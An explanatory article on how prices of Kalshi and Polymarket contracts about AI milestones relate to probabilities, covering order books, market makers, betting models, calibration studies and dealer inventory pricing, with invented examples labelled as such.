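# When prediction market prices on AI milestones can be read as probabilities

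## How an AI contract is traded and who sets its price

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose value depends on whether a future event happens. The two best known are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. Both list questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company's model will top a ranking on a given day. The prices come from offers that traders post. Whether a price of 37 cents means a 37% chance, as readers commonly assume, depends on who those traders are and what they want from the trade.

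### The contract and its collateral

People on these exchanges trade event contracts. A YES contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise; a NO contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. Exactly one of the two pays, so a YES and a NO together are always worth $1, and the exchange collects that dollar in advance. If YES trades at 37 cents, the buyer of YES puts up 37 cents and the buyer of NO puts up the other 63. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) reports that Kalshi's clearing house, the company that holds the money, checks every order before execution and rejects any that the trader's account cannot cover in full. Neither side can default or lose more than it has deposited.

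Polymarket does the same thing with digital tokens. When a 60-cent order for YES meets a 40-cent order for NO, the system converts the combined $1 into one YES token and one NO token and sends each to its buyer.

Full collateral also makes selling YES at 37 cents the same trade as buying NO at 63. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best offer to buy YES is 71 cents and the best offer to sell it is 74, so the best offer to buy NO is 26 and the best offer to sell it is 29.

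### Reading an order book

Traders set the prices, not the two exchanges. Each exchange keeps an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a contract at stated prices. A trader who posts a standing offer is a maker, and a trader who accepts one is a taker. The highest offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask.

Take an invented contract on whether an invented laboratory, Corvid AI, will release its next model by 31 March. The last trade, yesterday, was at 44 cents. The book for YES now looks like this:

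| Side | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 48 cents | 1,000 |
| Offers to sell | 43 cents | 500 |
| Offers to sell | 40 cents | 300 |
| Offers to buy | 31 cents | 200 |
| Offers to buy | 29 cents | 600 |
| Offers to buy | 25 cents | 1,000 |

The bid is 31 cents and the ask is 40 cents, so the midpoint, their average, is 35.5 cents. A buyer who wants one contract immediately pays 40 cents, and a seller receives 31 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of release is between 31% and 40% can't expect to profit from any offer in the order book, so the prices are consistent with any belief in that nine-point range.

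Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and ask as the probability, unless they are more than 10 cents apart, in which case it displays the last traded price. The table below shows how changes to the order book affect the displayed price. The second and third rows each start from the opening book.

| What happens | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Last price | Polymarket's display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
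| Opening book | 31 | 40 | 35.5 | 44 | 35.5% |
| The 31-cent bidder cancels | 29 | 40 | 34.5 | 44 | 44% |
| A taker buys 1,000 YES | 31 | 48 | 39.5 | 48 | 48% |

In the second row, a would-be buyer withdraws, and the displayed chance of release rises by 8.5 points with no trade and no news. In the third row, one taker buys 300 contracts at 40 cents, 500 at 43 and 200 at 48, for $431 before fees, and the displayed chance rises by 12.5 points. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price, and it can be large when the order book is thin.

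Kalshi uses a different convention for at least some of its figures. Its *Forecast Graph* describes the forecast for a numerical question as "based on trades made", and a trade-based figure for Corvid AI would start the day at 44. The midpoint and last price can differ even when the spread is narrow. A sample contract in Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* has a spread of one cent, a midpoint of 8.5 cents and a last price of 9.0 cents. That half-cent difference is trivial at even odds, but it is a sizeable part of the estimate on a contract this cheap.

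### Who the makers are

Members of Kalshi trade with each other. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* sorts them into directional traders, who think a price is wrong; hedgers, who want protection against an outside risk and will pay slightly more than a fair price for it; and market makers, whose business is quoting prices to buy and sell. Most members are private individuals.

Kalshi's market makers include designated firms and ordinary members. The designated firms belong to a closed programme, in which they agree to quote both buy and sell prices in return for lower fees and adjusted position limits. An open programme rewards ordinary members for posting useful offers. Kalshi's 2024 *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required the designated firms to quote only in designated contracts during specified hours, so joining the programme did not by itself oblige a firm to quote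 on any given AI question.

Susquehanna International Group, a large trading firm in options and exchange-traded funds, was the first big institution to join, according to Kalshi's *Liquid prediction markets are finally here*. Susquehanna now calls itself the largest market maker in prediction markets. Other large stock-trading firms, including Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, had not joined by March 2026, when Bartlett and O'Hara's data end. Kalshi also has a trading affiliate, Kalshi Trading, set up to support liquidity "principally through spread trading", according to Kalshi's *Notice of Affiliate Entity Member* (2021).

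Kalshi estimates that big firms account for only about 5% of matched bids, according to Bartlett and O'Hara. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals. The estimate counts matches without weighting them by size, so the firms' share of the money may well be higher.

Many of these market makers are programs. Malpani, in *Mapping Kalshi's RFQ Layer*, surveyed the bots in a side channel where a trader asks for a price on a position and makers answer privately. Two bots answered half of all requests, and none answered requests on the non-sports markets in the test. Edelstein (2026) interviewed one of the people behind such quotes, a partner in a firm that prices parlays, which are bets that combine several events. Automated quoting is concentrated in high-volume markets, so traders in an AI contract cannot count on it.

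### Why holding to settlement is riskier

A dealer is a maker who quotes both a bid and an ask as a business. In the usual account, the dealer buys at the bid, sells at the ask and ends up holding no contracts. In the Corvid AI book, this earns the dealer 9 cents a contract and leaves them with no financial stake in what the laboratory does.

Suppose instead that sellers take the dealer's 31-cent bid and nobody takes the ask. The dealer then has an inventory, or net holding, of 200 YES contracts bought for $62. The dealer gains $138 if the model appears by 31 March and loses the whole $62 if it does not. If the dealer's own estimate of 35.5% is exactly right, the expected profit is 4.5 cents a contract, with a standard deviation of about 48 cents. Holding more contracts does not average the risk away, because they all win or lose together.

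A dealer holding the losing side of an event contract at settlement loses everything paid for it, whereas a share dealer who buys just before bad news usually loses a few cents as the price drifts down. The event contract dealer also has little to hedge with. A dealer in a company's stock options can hedge by trading its shares, but no asset tracks the launch date of one model. Bartlett and O'Hara report that the lack of a hedge helped keep the big share-trading firms away.

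Using Polymarket's public record, Bartlett and O'Hara found that the median market maker held a position in full until settlement, and that makers held 92% of positions to the end in markets that depended on a single event. They explain that traders with good information all arrive on the same side, which leaves the maker nobody to resell to. Exiting also means accepting someone else's offer, which on a one-cent spread gives back nearly all the profit, and the maker has already posted the collateral. They compare the business to underwriting insurance. A maker who expects to hold a position until settlement has to consider both the event's probability and how much of the risk it already carries when setting a quote.

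### What decides an AI contract

AI contracts differ in what settles them, and so in who might know the answer early. The most heavily documented ones are settled by a leaderboard on a set date. *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), from the market-tracking site DeFi Rate, gives the rules for December 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket both use the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI models and vote. Kalshi lists named models and checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December. Polymarket lists companies and checks at noon. If two companies are still tied after the tie-breaks, Polymarket picks the winner by alphabetical order.

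These details affected the results in October 2026, when Google won on Polymarket but every model Kalshi had listed for the month lost, because Kalshi's list did not include every model that could finish first. For the same reason, adding up the prices of the listed Claude models does not give the probability that Anthropic, their maker, comes top. A model can also top Arena without being the best at a given task. A former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in Asterisk (2026) that Arena should score performance instead of counting votes, and that Kalshi's weekly version covers too short a period to inform any decision.

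The outcome of a release contract depends on whether a company makes a product available by a deadline. The company sets the launch date, and its staff can know it weeks before everyone else. The contract also has to specify whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release.

An announcement contract pays out based on what a company says. The price of a contract on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, therefore depends on what traders expect its executives to say. The executives might announce AGI early for commercial reasons, or never announce it.

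Contracts on government acts, such as the signing of an AI bill, depend on legislators and officials. Information is spread among more people, though the final step can still depend on one person's signature. Companies that the law would affect may also want the contract as insurance.

Bartlett and O'Hara divide Kalshi's markets by how concentrated private information is likely to be. Their "single-name" group covers events specific to one company or person, such as a chief executive's departure or a stock-market listing. Their "broad-based" group covers subjects such as inflation and share indices, where no insider has a decisive advantage. Contracts on AI releases and announcements are clearly single-name by this test. Leaderboard contracts fall between the two groups, because thousands of voters produce the ranking but a company knows which model it is about to submit.

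### How much of the trading concerns AI

AI contracts account for very little prediction market trading. Combined weekly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket's two venues reached $19.46 billion in late September 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026). The September contracts on the top AI model drew about $4.5 million over their whole life, roughly 0.02% of that week's volume.

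Sport made up 90.4% of Kalshi's volume for 12 to 18 January 2026, and science and technology 0.1%, or $1.8 million out of $2.15 billion, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets*. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the doubling to sport. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, reported that parlays alone made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on one September weekend.

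Polymarket is more varied than Kalshi. Politics made up 32% of its volume in data to April 2026, compared with 4% of Kalshi's (Pew Research Center, 2026). The imbalance between sport and science is also smaller by number of listings than by money traded. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 20,330 science markets on Polymarket and 357,359 sport markets.

Asterisk tried to measure directly how much prediction market trading is informative. It started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed categories that could never be useful, and sorted the rest by how they might benefit a reader. That left 6,797 markets with a volume of around $466 million a month, about 2% of a month's trading at the pace of January's record week.

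The same analysis puts total trading volume on AI leaderboard questions at $25 million, which looks too low. DeFi Rate's table shows about $110 million for Polymarket's monthly top-model contracts from August 2025 to February 2026, including $36 million in December 2025 alone. The two counts probably include different markets. By October 2026, monthly volume had fallen to $4.2 million on Polymarket and under $100,000 on Kalshi. The Kalshi figure overstates the money spent because it counts every contract at its $1 face value, even if the buyer paid three cents.

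### What the price could be a price of

The exchanges are inconsistent about what their numbers mean. Polymarket says that the price "directly represents the market's belief", which must mean the beliefs of people, since a market has none of its own. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* says that prices accurately reflect the participants' "consensus opinion", but its *Price Graph* warns that the percentages "don't offer absolute probabilities".

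A contract's price could match the average belief of its traders or the belief of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling at that price. Suppose five people put the chance of the Corvid AI release at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and each will trade one contract. Their average is 42%, but buyers and sellers balance only at 30 cents, where two people want YES, two want NO and the person at 30% is indifferent. The price therefore matches the marginal trader's belief and is 12 points below the average.

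The price might also be a dealer's break-even quote. A dealer in the same market might agree with the 42% average but already hold several thousand YES contracts and not want more. That dealer might bid 33 and ask 37 to discourage sellers and attract buyers, and the screen would show the midpoint, 35%. A dealer who suspected that the next buyer worked at the laboratory would also move the quotes, but to guard against trading with someone better informed.

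The same event, with the same opinions about it, can therefore have a price of 42, 30 or 35 cents, depending on whose trade sets it. Someone who quotes the price as a probability usually wants to know how often events at that price come true. Prices are well calibrated when they match those frequencies, so that contracts at 30 cents, for example, pay out 30% of the time. None of the three mechanisms guarantees good calibration, and each fails in different circumstances, so the useful questions about an AI contract are which mechanism sets its price and how far that price is from the frequency.

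## The view that the price is the crowd's probability

On the simplest reading, a price is the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Kalshi converts a price of p cents directly into a p% chance in a guide for traders, and Polymarket does the same, although Kalshi's notes on graphs are more cautious.

Economists who defend this reading claim both that the price equals the traders' average belief and that prices are well calibrated. A price can match the average belief and still poorly predict how often such events happen, because the traders may be wrong on average.

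### The case for trusting the price

In *Prediction Markets* (2004), the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz set out the best-known version of the case. They argue that a market pays people to find information and reveal what they really think, and supplies a rule for combining their answers. Most traders can be irrational, because anyone who notices that a price is too low can profit by buying until it no longer is. Only the marginal trades have to be motivated by profit. For example, some New York gamblers bet on the Yankees out of loyalty, but always betting against the Yankees in the 1990s would still have lost money.

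Their main evidence came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa. In the week before the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, its prices missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup poll. But those contracts paid in proportion to the vote, so their prices were forecasts of vote share rather than probabilities.

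A contest that scored forecasts for every game of the 2003 American football season provides a better test of probabilities. Two mock entries that used the prices on two sports exchanges as their forecasts finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also thought that markets probably misprice unlikely events, because people tend to overvalue small probabilities. They added that traders can't aggregate information that nobody has. The markets on whether inspectors would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq misled people as badly as general public opinion did.

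### From beliefs to a price

The 2004 article assumed that a price measures a probability if traders are indifferent to risk. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replaced this assumption with a model in which traders take the price as given and have logarithmic utility, meaning they value each doubling of their wealth equally. These traders bet more when they disagree more with the price, but they never stake everything on an uncertain event.

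Call a trader's wealth w, the trader's belief that the event will happen q, and the price of YES p. A trader who buys x contracts ends up with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it does not. The trader therefore chooses x to maximise

q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero and solving gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A negative x means buying NO. The demand is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price, and the denominator is the same for everyone. Each YES contract needs someone on the other side, so the x's of all the traders must add up to zero. That happens only when the w(q − p) terms add up to zero, which gives

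p = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w).

The price is the average belief, with each belief weighted by the wealth of the person who holds it. Suppose three such people trade the Corvid AI release contract:

| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Trade at 40 cents | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $1,000 | 28% | Buys 500 NO | $300 |
| Ben | $600 | 50% | Buys 250 YES | $100 |
| Cleo | $400 | 55% | Buys 250 YES | $100 |

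The weighted average is (280 + 300 + 220) / 2,000, or 40%. At 40 cents, Ada wants as many NO contracts as the other two want YES contracts. At 44 cents, close to the unweighted average of the three beliefs, Ada would want about 650 NO contracts and the others only about 325 YES contracts, so the price would fall.

In this model, the price weights each trader's belief by wealth, so Ada's opinion counts for as much as the other two combined. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see this as a possible advantage, since people who forecast well should get richer and so gain weight. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price in a large crowd is the plain average of the beliefs. If each belief is also the truth plus some random error, that average is a good estimate of the truth.

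The average of traders' beliefs can still be too cautious when they hold different evidence. Suppose the chance of a release starts at 50%, and two people each find a separate clue that would justify 70% by itself. Someone with both clues should multiply the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average belief is 70%, and so is the price, unless the traders infer something from each other's bets.

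Suppose two logarithmic bettors have $100 each and beliefs of 80% and 40%. At 60 cents, the average of their beliefs, one wants about 83 YES contracts and the other about 83 NO contracts, so an exchange can match them and the averaging result holds. A newsletter post, *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities*, uses the same beliefs and equal wealth to dispute this result, and puts the price at 66.7 cents. At that price the two stake the same number of dollars, $40 each, but this buys 60 YES contracts and 120 NO contracts, which an exchange can't match.

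### Manski's objection

The result depends on how people size their bets. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, had earlier analyzed a different rule in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). He assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, and that each has a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. Such traders stake their whole budget whenever they expect a profit.

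Suppose everyone has a budget of $1 and a share s of the traders believe that the event is more likely than the price p. Each of them buys 1/p YES contracts. The remaining 1 − s each buy 1/(1 − p) NO contracts. The two sides match when

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p),

which is true only when s = p. At a price of 20 cents, 20% of the traders have beliefs above 20% and the other 80% have beliefs below it. The price reveals nothing else about what they think.

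A 20-cent price is therefore compatible with an average belief anywhere from 4% to 36%. The average is lowest, at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, if the 80% all think the event is impossible and the 20% have beliefs barely above 20%. It is highest, at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36, if the 80% have beliefs barely below 20% and the 20% are certain that the event will happen. By the same reasoning, the average belief is between p² and 2p − p² for any price p.

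Manski applied the bounds to a contract that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had used to gauge the risk of war. It paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June 2003, and it traded at 75 cents in early October 2002. The traders' average belief could have been anything from 56% to 94%. Manski also showed that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it, and he suggested that people who want to know what a crowd believes consider surveying it.

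The range of possible average beliefs is narrower in percentage points when the price is near 0 or 100 cents, and Manski describes such prices as very informative. For unlikely events, though, the range can still be wide in relative terms. At 5 cents the bounds are 0.25% and 9.75%, so the highest possible average is 39 times the lowest.

### The reply, and how much the betting rule matters

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had found a worst case. The traders in his model bet as much when they disagree with the price by one point as when they disagree by 70, while people who dislike risk bet little when they nearly agree with the price. In their simulations of traders who dislike risk, with beliefs spread evenly over a 10-point range, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief. His bounds also require beliefs to bunch at two extreme values.

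They supported this with two comparisons between prices and stated beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. They worked out which distributions of beliefs fit both numbers, and the average belief was between 54% and 59% whichever betting rule they assumed. This is a weak test, because all the models give nearly the same average belief when a price is close to 50 cents.

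The other comparison used the football contest, with an average of 1,320 players per game. The players' average beliefs were close to the prices on a real-money exchange, though the prices were a little further from 50 cents. But neither the players nor the poll respondents were the people trading.

In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that when traders have logarithmic utility, the price is the budget-weighted average of their beliefs. He added that this relationship changes with traders' attitudes to risk, so the price depends on their beliefs, budgets and risk preferences.

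The disagreement matters much more for some contracts than for others. The table below gives the price under four betting rules for two invented crowds whose members have equal budgets. The first is the group of five from the previous section, whose beliefs about the Corvid AI release are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The second trades a contract on whether a company will announce AGI this year. In this crowd, 90% of members put the chance at 1%, and 10% put it at 60%.

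| How each trader bets | Corvid AI release (average belief 42%) | AGI announcement (average belief 6.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| One contract each | 30 cents | 1 cent |
| Whole budget, as in Manski's model | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Logarithmic utility | 42 cents | 6.9 cents |
| More cautious (relative risk aversion of 3) | 42 cents | 2.7 cents |

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike gambling a given fraction of their wealth, and logarithmic utility corresponds to a value of 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that a value of 5 best fit the football prices and a value of 1 or 2 best fit a set of stock-option prices, so the bottom row is plausible.

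For the release contract, every rule except the one in which each trader trades a single contract gives a price within two cents of the average belief. For the AGI contract, the price can be less than half the average belief or nearly 50% above it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warn that prices are less reliable near $0 and $1 and when beliefs vary widely, and AGI contracts tend to have both problems.

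Traders on today's exchanges may also not bet in proportion to their wealth. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) report in *Makers and Takers* that the median trade on Kalshi was $35. They think such small stakes are very unlikely to fit the logarithmic rule, and they assume equal stakes in their own model.

### The record of 313,972 Kalshi prices

Researchers compare prices with results to learn how often events at a given price happen, which none of these models can show. Bürgi and colleagues used Kalshi's transaction records from its launch in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that had been open for at least 24 hours, had at least $1,000 in trading and had a final spread of no more than 20 cents. That left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events.

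For each contract they recorded the final price and, when available, the price at 24-hour intervals going back up to ten days. Counting both the YES and the NO side of each trade gave 313,972 prices. About two-thirds were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more.

The prices were informative, in that more expensive contracts paid out more often and the errors shrank as closing time approached. But they also showed a clear favourite-longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to all the YES prices, and it implies that a 5-cent contract pays out about 3.4% of the time, a 50-cent contract about 50% and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%.

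An error of 1.6 points is nearly a third of a 5-cent stake. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average after fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers, and only takers paid fees at the time. Both sides can lose on average because these figures give each purchase the same weight, so a 5-cent contract that expires worthless counts as much as a 95-cent contract that pays out. Takers made 56.5% of the purchases at 10 cents or less, and makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. The price of a cheap contract is therefore especially likely to be too high when the last trade came from an eager buyer accepting an offer.

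The bias was largest in the fifth of contracts with the lowest trading volume but hardly changed across the rest, so heavier trading did not remove it. It was weaker in 2025 than in 2024, though the 2025 data cover only four months.

Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people disagree and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the version that best fits the data, the average belief is 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so people on average put a true 10% chance at 13.6%. Without that bias, the model predicts that makers would earn the most on cheap contracts, but makers lost money on them.

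If this is right, the price of a long shot can be a fair summary of what the crowd thinks, even though the crowd is wrong. But in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations, traders with little aversion to risk push prices towards 50 cents even when their average belief is accurate. A record of prices and results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, since it doesn't include traders' beliefs.

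### Bias by subject and horizon

A larger study suggests that the size of the bias depends on the subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

for each subject and length of time to settlement, using prices from 5 to 95 cents. If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, which is the favourite-longshot bias again. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

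The table gives some of Le's values of b for Kalshi. The last column gives the chance implied by a 20-cent price, using the value of b for more than a month and assuming that a is zero.

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before settlement | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month | What 20 cents means over 1 month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 8% |
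| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 21% |

Political prices were compressed towards 50 cents at almost every horizon. In Le's example, a political contract at 70 cents a week before settlement corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Polymarket's political prices were compressed too, with an average b of 1.45 against 1.06 for sport. Prices for most subjects were also further from the observed frequencies when settlement was more than a month away, which could partly be due to the cost of tying up money.

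One of Le's results is some evidence against the idea that weighting beliefs by money improves them. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices of the largest trades were further from the frequencies. Polymarket's data did not clearly show the same pattern.

The two studies disagree about politics. Bürgi and colleagues found a smaller tilt there than in most other categories, and it was not statistically significant. Le gives more weight to large trades and includes prices from months before settlement, while Bürgi and colleagues use one price a day for each contract, for no more than ten days.

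There are also far fewer independent events than trades. Le's political trades on Kalshi cover only 850 events, and some of the strongest compression was in Electoral College contracts, many of which depended on the same national election. After accounting for trades that share an event, he estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise.

### What calibration leaves open for AI contracts

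Calibration is a property of a group of contracts. A contract priced at 37 cents pays $1 or nothing when it settles, and neither result shows that 37% was wrong. Detecting an error requires many settled contracts at similar prices, and smaller errors require more of them.

If 20-cent AI contracts paid out 8% of the time, it would take about 45 independent contracts for the gap between price and payout rate to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If 5-cent contracts paid out 3.4% of the time, as on Kalshi's fitted line, it would take about 740.

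Few AI milestone contracts have settled, and many of those that have are not independent. If ten contracts cover which company will top one month's leaderboard, the same result settles all ten, and the same few companies compete every month.

Neither study has an AI category. Bürgi and colleagues sort Kalshi's contracts into subjects such as finance, weather and politics, with an "other" group for the rest. In Le's data, Polymarket's technology launches are in a mixed group with celebrity events and internet memes, which makes up 42.5% of the platform's markets. Even if such a group is well calibrated on average, the AI contracts in it might not be, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

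A well-calibrated price is not necessarily useful. If one in ten of the companies listed each month came top, a price of 10 cents on every company would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from it which company was ahead.

Checking whether prices match probabilities is easier when the same kind of event happens repeatedly. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, used Kalshi contracts on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. Subtracting each price from the one before gives the chance that inflation will fall between the two thresholds, and these chances together form a probability distribution.

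For headline inflation, the average of that distribution had a typical error of 0.169 percentage points, compared with 0.280 for a forecast that repeats the average of the last three months. The headline sample has 46 monthly releases, whereas a company can announce AGI for the first time only once.

For now, anyone estimating a probability from an AI contract's price has to rely on the track record of contracts on some other subject, and the estimate depends heavily on which subject. Suppose a contract on whether the president will sign an AI bill costs 20 cents two months before the deadline. At face value, that is a 20% chance. If the contract behaves like the political contracts Le studied do that long before the deadline, the chance is about 8%.

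## The view that dealers' positions move the price

A thin market may lack the crowd of traders who, in the previous section's models, buy and sell until the two sides balance. Someone who wants to buy 500 contracts right away takes whatever offers are in the order book, and a dealer may have posted most of them. A dealer's quotes depend on what the dealer already holds as well as on what the dealer believes. A dealer who has sold many YES contracts loses money if the event happens, and so raises both the bid and the ask to attract sellers and discourage buyers. The displayed probability then rises even though nobody has learned anything about the event.

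### The reservation price of a share dealer

Economists first worked out this effect for shares. *Optimal dealer pricing under transactions and return uncertainty* (Ho and Stoll, 1981) models a single risk-averse dealer who quotes a bid and an ask around a "true" price that everyone agrees on. Customers arrive at random, and fewer arrive when the dealer charges more.

Krause (2005), in *An Introduction to Market Microstructure Theory*, works through this model and a simpler one that Stoll published in 1978. In the simpler model, the dealer's cost per dollar of buying an order of size Q is zσ²(Q/2 + I), where z is the dealer's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the share's return and I is the inventory. The cost of selling is the same with the sign of I reversed. The spread is the sum of the two costs, so I cancels out, and inventory moves both quotes up or down together without changing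 the spread. A dealer with a large enough holding will sell below the true price.

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, adapted the approach to electronic order books. Their formula for the reservation price, at which a dealer is indifferent to one more trade, is

r = s − qγσ²(T − t).

Here s is the market's midpoint and q is the number of shares the dealer holds, which is negative if the dealer has sold more than they bought. γ is the dealer's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the price per unit of time, t is the current time, and T is the time at which the dealer adds up the profit.

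The formula comes from imagining a dealer who stops trading and holds q shares until T. The price at T will be s on average, with a variance of σ²(T − t). The dealer has exponential utility, which means that their dislike of a gamble of a given size in dollars does not depend on how rich they are. To such a dealer, the holding is worth its expected value minus half of γ times its variance:

qs − ½γq²σ²(T − t).

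One more share adds s − (q + ½)γσ²(T − t) to this value, which is the most the dealer would pay for it. Giving up a share takes away s − (q − ½)γσ²(T − t), which is the least the dealer would accept for it. The average of these two prices is r.

In Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, the share price starts at $100 and has a standard deviation of $2 over the whole period, and γ is 0.1. Each share held lowers the reservation price by 40 cents at the start, by 20 cents halfway through and by nothing at the end. A dealer who holds two shares at the start bids about $98.35 and asks about $100.05, so a buyer pays about 5 cents more than the share price and a seller gets about $1.65 less. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a dealer who ignored inventory but quoted the same average spread made more money on average than one who adjusted for inventory, but the profits varied more.

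The adjustment shrinks to zero at T because Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that the dealer can then sell everything at the midpoint. A dealer who still holds event contracts at settlement cannot do that.

### The version for a contract that pays $1 or nothing

A general pricing rule in Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, covers this case. Let π be the dealer's belief that the event will happen. Let u₁ be the value to the dealer of an extra dollar if it happens, and u₀ the value of an extra dollar if it does not. The price at which the dealer is indifferent to a very small trade is

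p = πu₁ / (πu₁ + (1 − π)u₀).

A dealer who has sold many YES contracts will be poorer if the event happens. An extra dollar is worth more to them in that case, so the price p is above the probability π.

With exponential utility, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to e^(−m/τ) to someone with wealth m. The constant τ is the dealer's risk tolerance in dollars, the inverse of γ. A dealer who holds q YES contracts is q dollars richer if the event happens than if it does not, so u₁/u₀ is e^(−q/τ). Dividing p by 1 − p gives

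p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × e^(−q/τ),

and taking logarithms gives

log-odds(p) = log-odds(π) − q/τ.

The dealer's cash drops out, so the price they originally got for the contracts doesn't matter. The LMSR, a formula some operators use to quote prices automatically, has the same form.

Suppose a dealer puts the chance that Corvid AI will top the Arena leaderboard at the end of June at 12%. The dealer has sold 5,000 more YES contracts than they bought, so q is −5,000. Their risk tolerance, τ, is $10,000, which means they would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that wins $10,000 or loses $4,900. The log-odds of 12% are ln(0.12/0.88), or −1.99. Subtracting q/τ, which is −0.5, gives −1.49, which converts back to a price of 18.4%.

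The dealer still thinks Corvid AI has a 12% chance of winning. They will pay up to 18.4 cents to buy back a single contract that they think is worth 12, because doing so cuts their loss if Corvid AI wins. They won't sell another for less than 18.4 cents, because the extra 6.4 cents compensates them for the added risk. For a block of 1,000, they would pay up to 17.6 cents per contract or sell for at least 19.1.

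The table gives the reservation price for other positions and beliefs, with the same risk tolerance.

| Net position in YES | Belief of 2% | Belief of 12% | Belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 held | 0.7% | 4.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,000 held | 1.2% | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| None | 2.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 sold | 3.3% | 18.4% | 62.2% |
| 10,000 sold | 5.3% | 27.0% | 73.1% |

The price shifts by the most percentage points for events near even odds, but the shift is largest relative to the probability for unlikely events. A dealer who has sold 10,000 contracts prices a 2% chance at more than 4%.

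The share dealer's formula gives a similar answer for small positions if the variance of a contract's payoff, π(1 − π), replaces σ²(T − t). The reservation price is then π − qπ(1 − π)/τ, which is 17.3 cents in the Corvid AI example, about a cent too low. The formula fails for large positions. For a dealer who believes the probability is 50% and has sold 25,000 contracts, it gives a reservation price of $1.125, although a contract can never pay more than $1. The log-odds formula gives 92.4 cents.

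An observer usually knows neither q nor τ. Someone who sees only a price of 18.4 cents cannot tell whether a dealer with a tolerance of $10,000 has no position and believes the probability is 18.4%, has sold 5,000 contracts and believes it is 12%, or holds 5,000 and believes it is 27%.

How to read the price also depends on why other people bought the 5,000 contracts. Suppose a single buyer with the dealer's risk tolerance bought them all and believes the probability is 27%. This buyer would stop buying at 18.4 cents, which is halfway in log-odds between the dealer's 12% and the buyer's 27%. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) proves more generally that when traders with exponential utility keep trading with a market maker who also has exponential utility, the price settles at a geometric mean of everyone's beliefs, weighted by risk tolerance.

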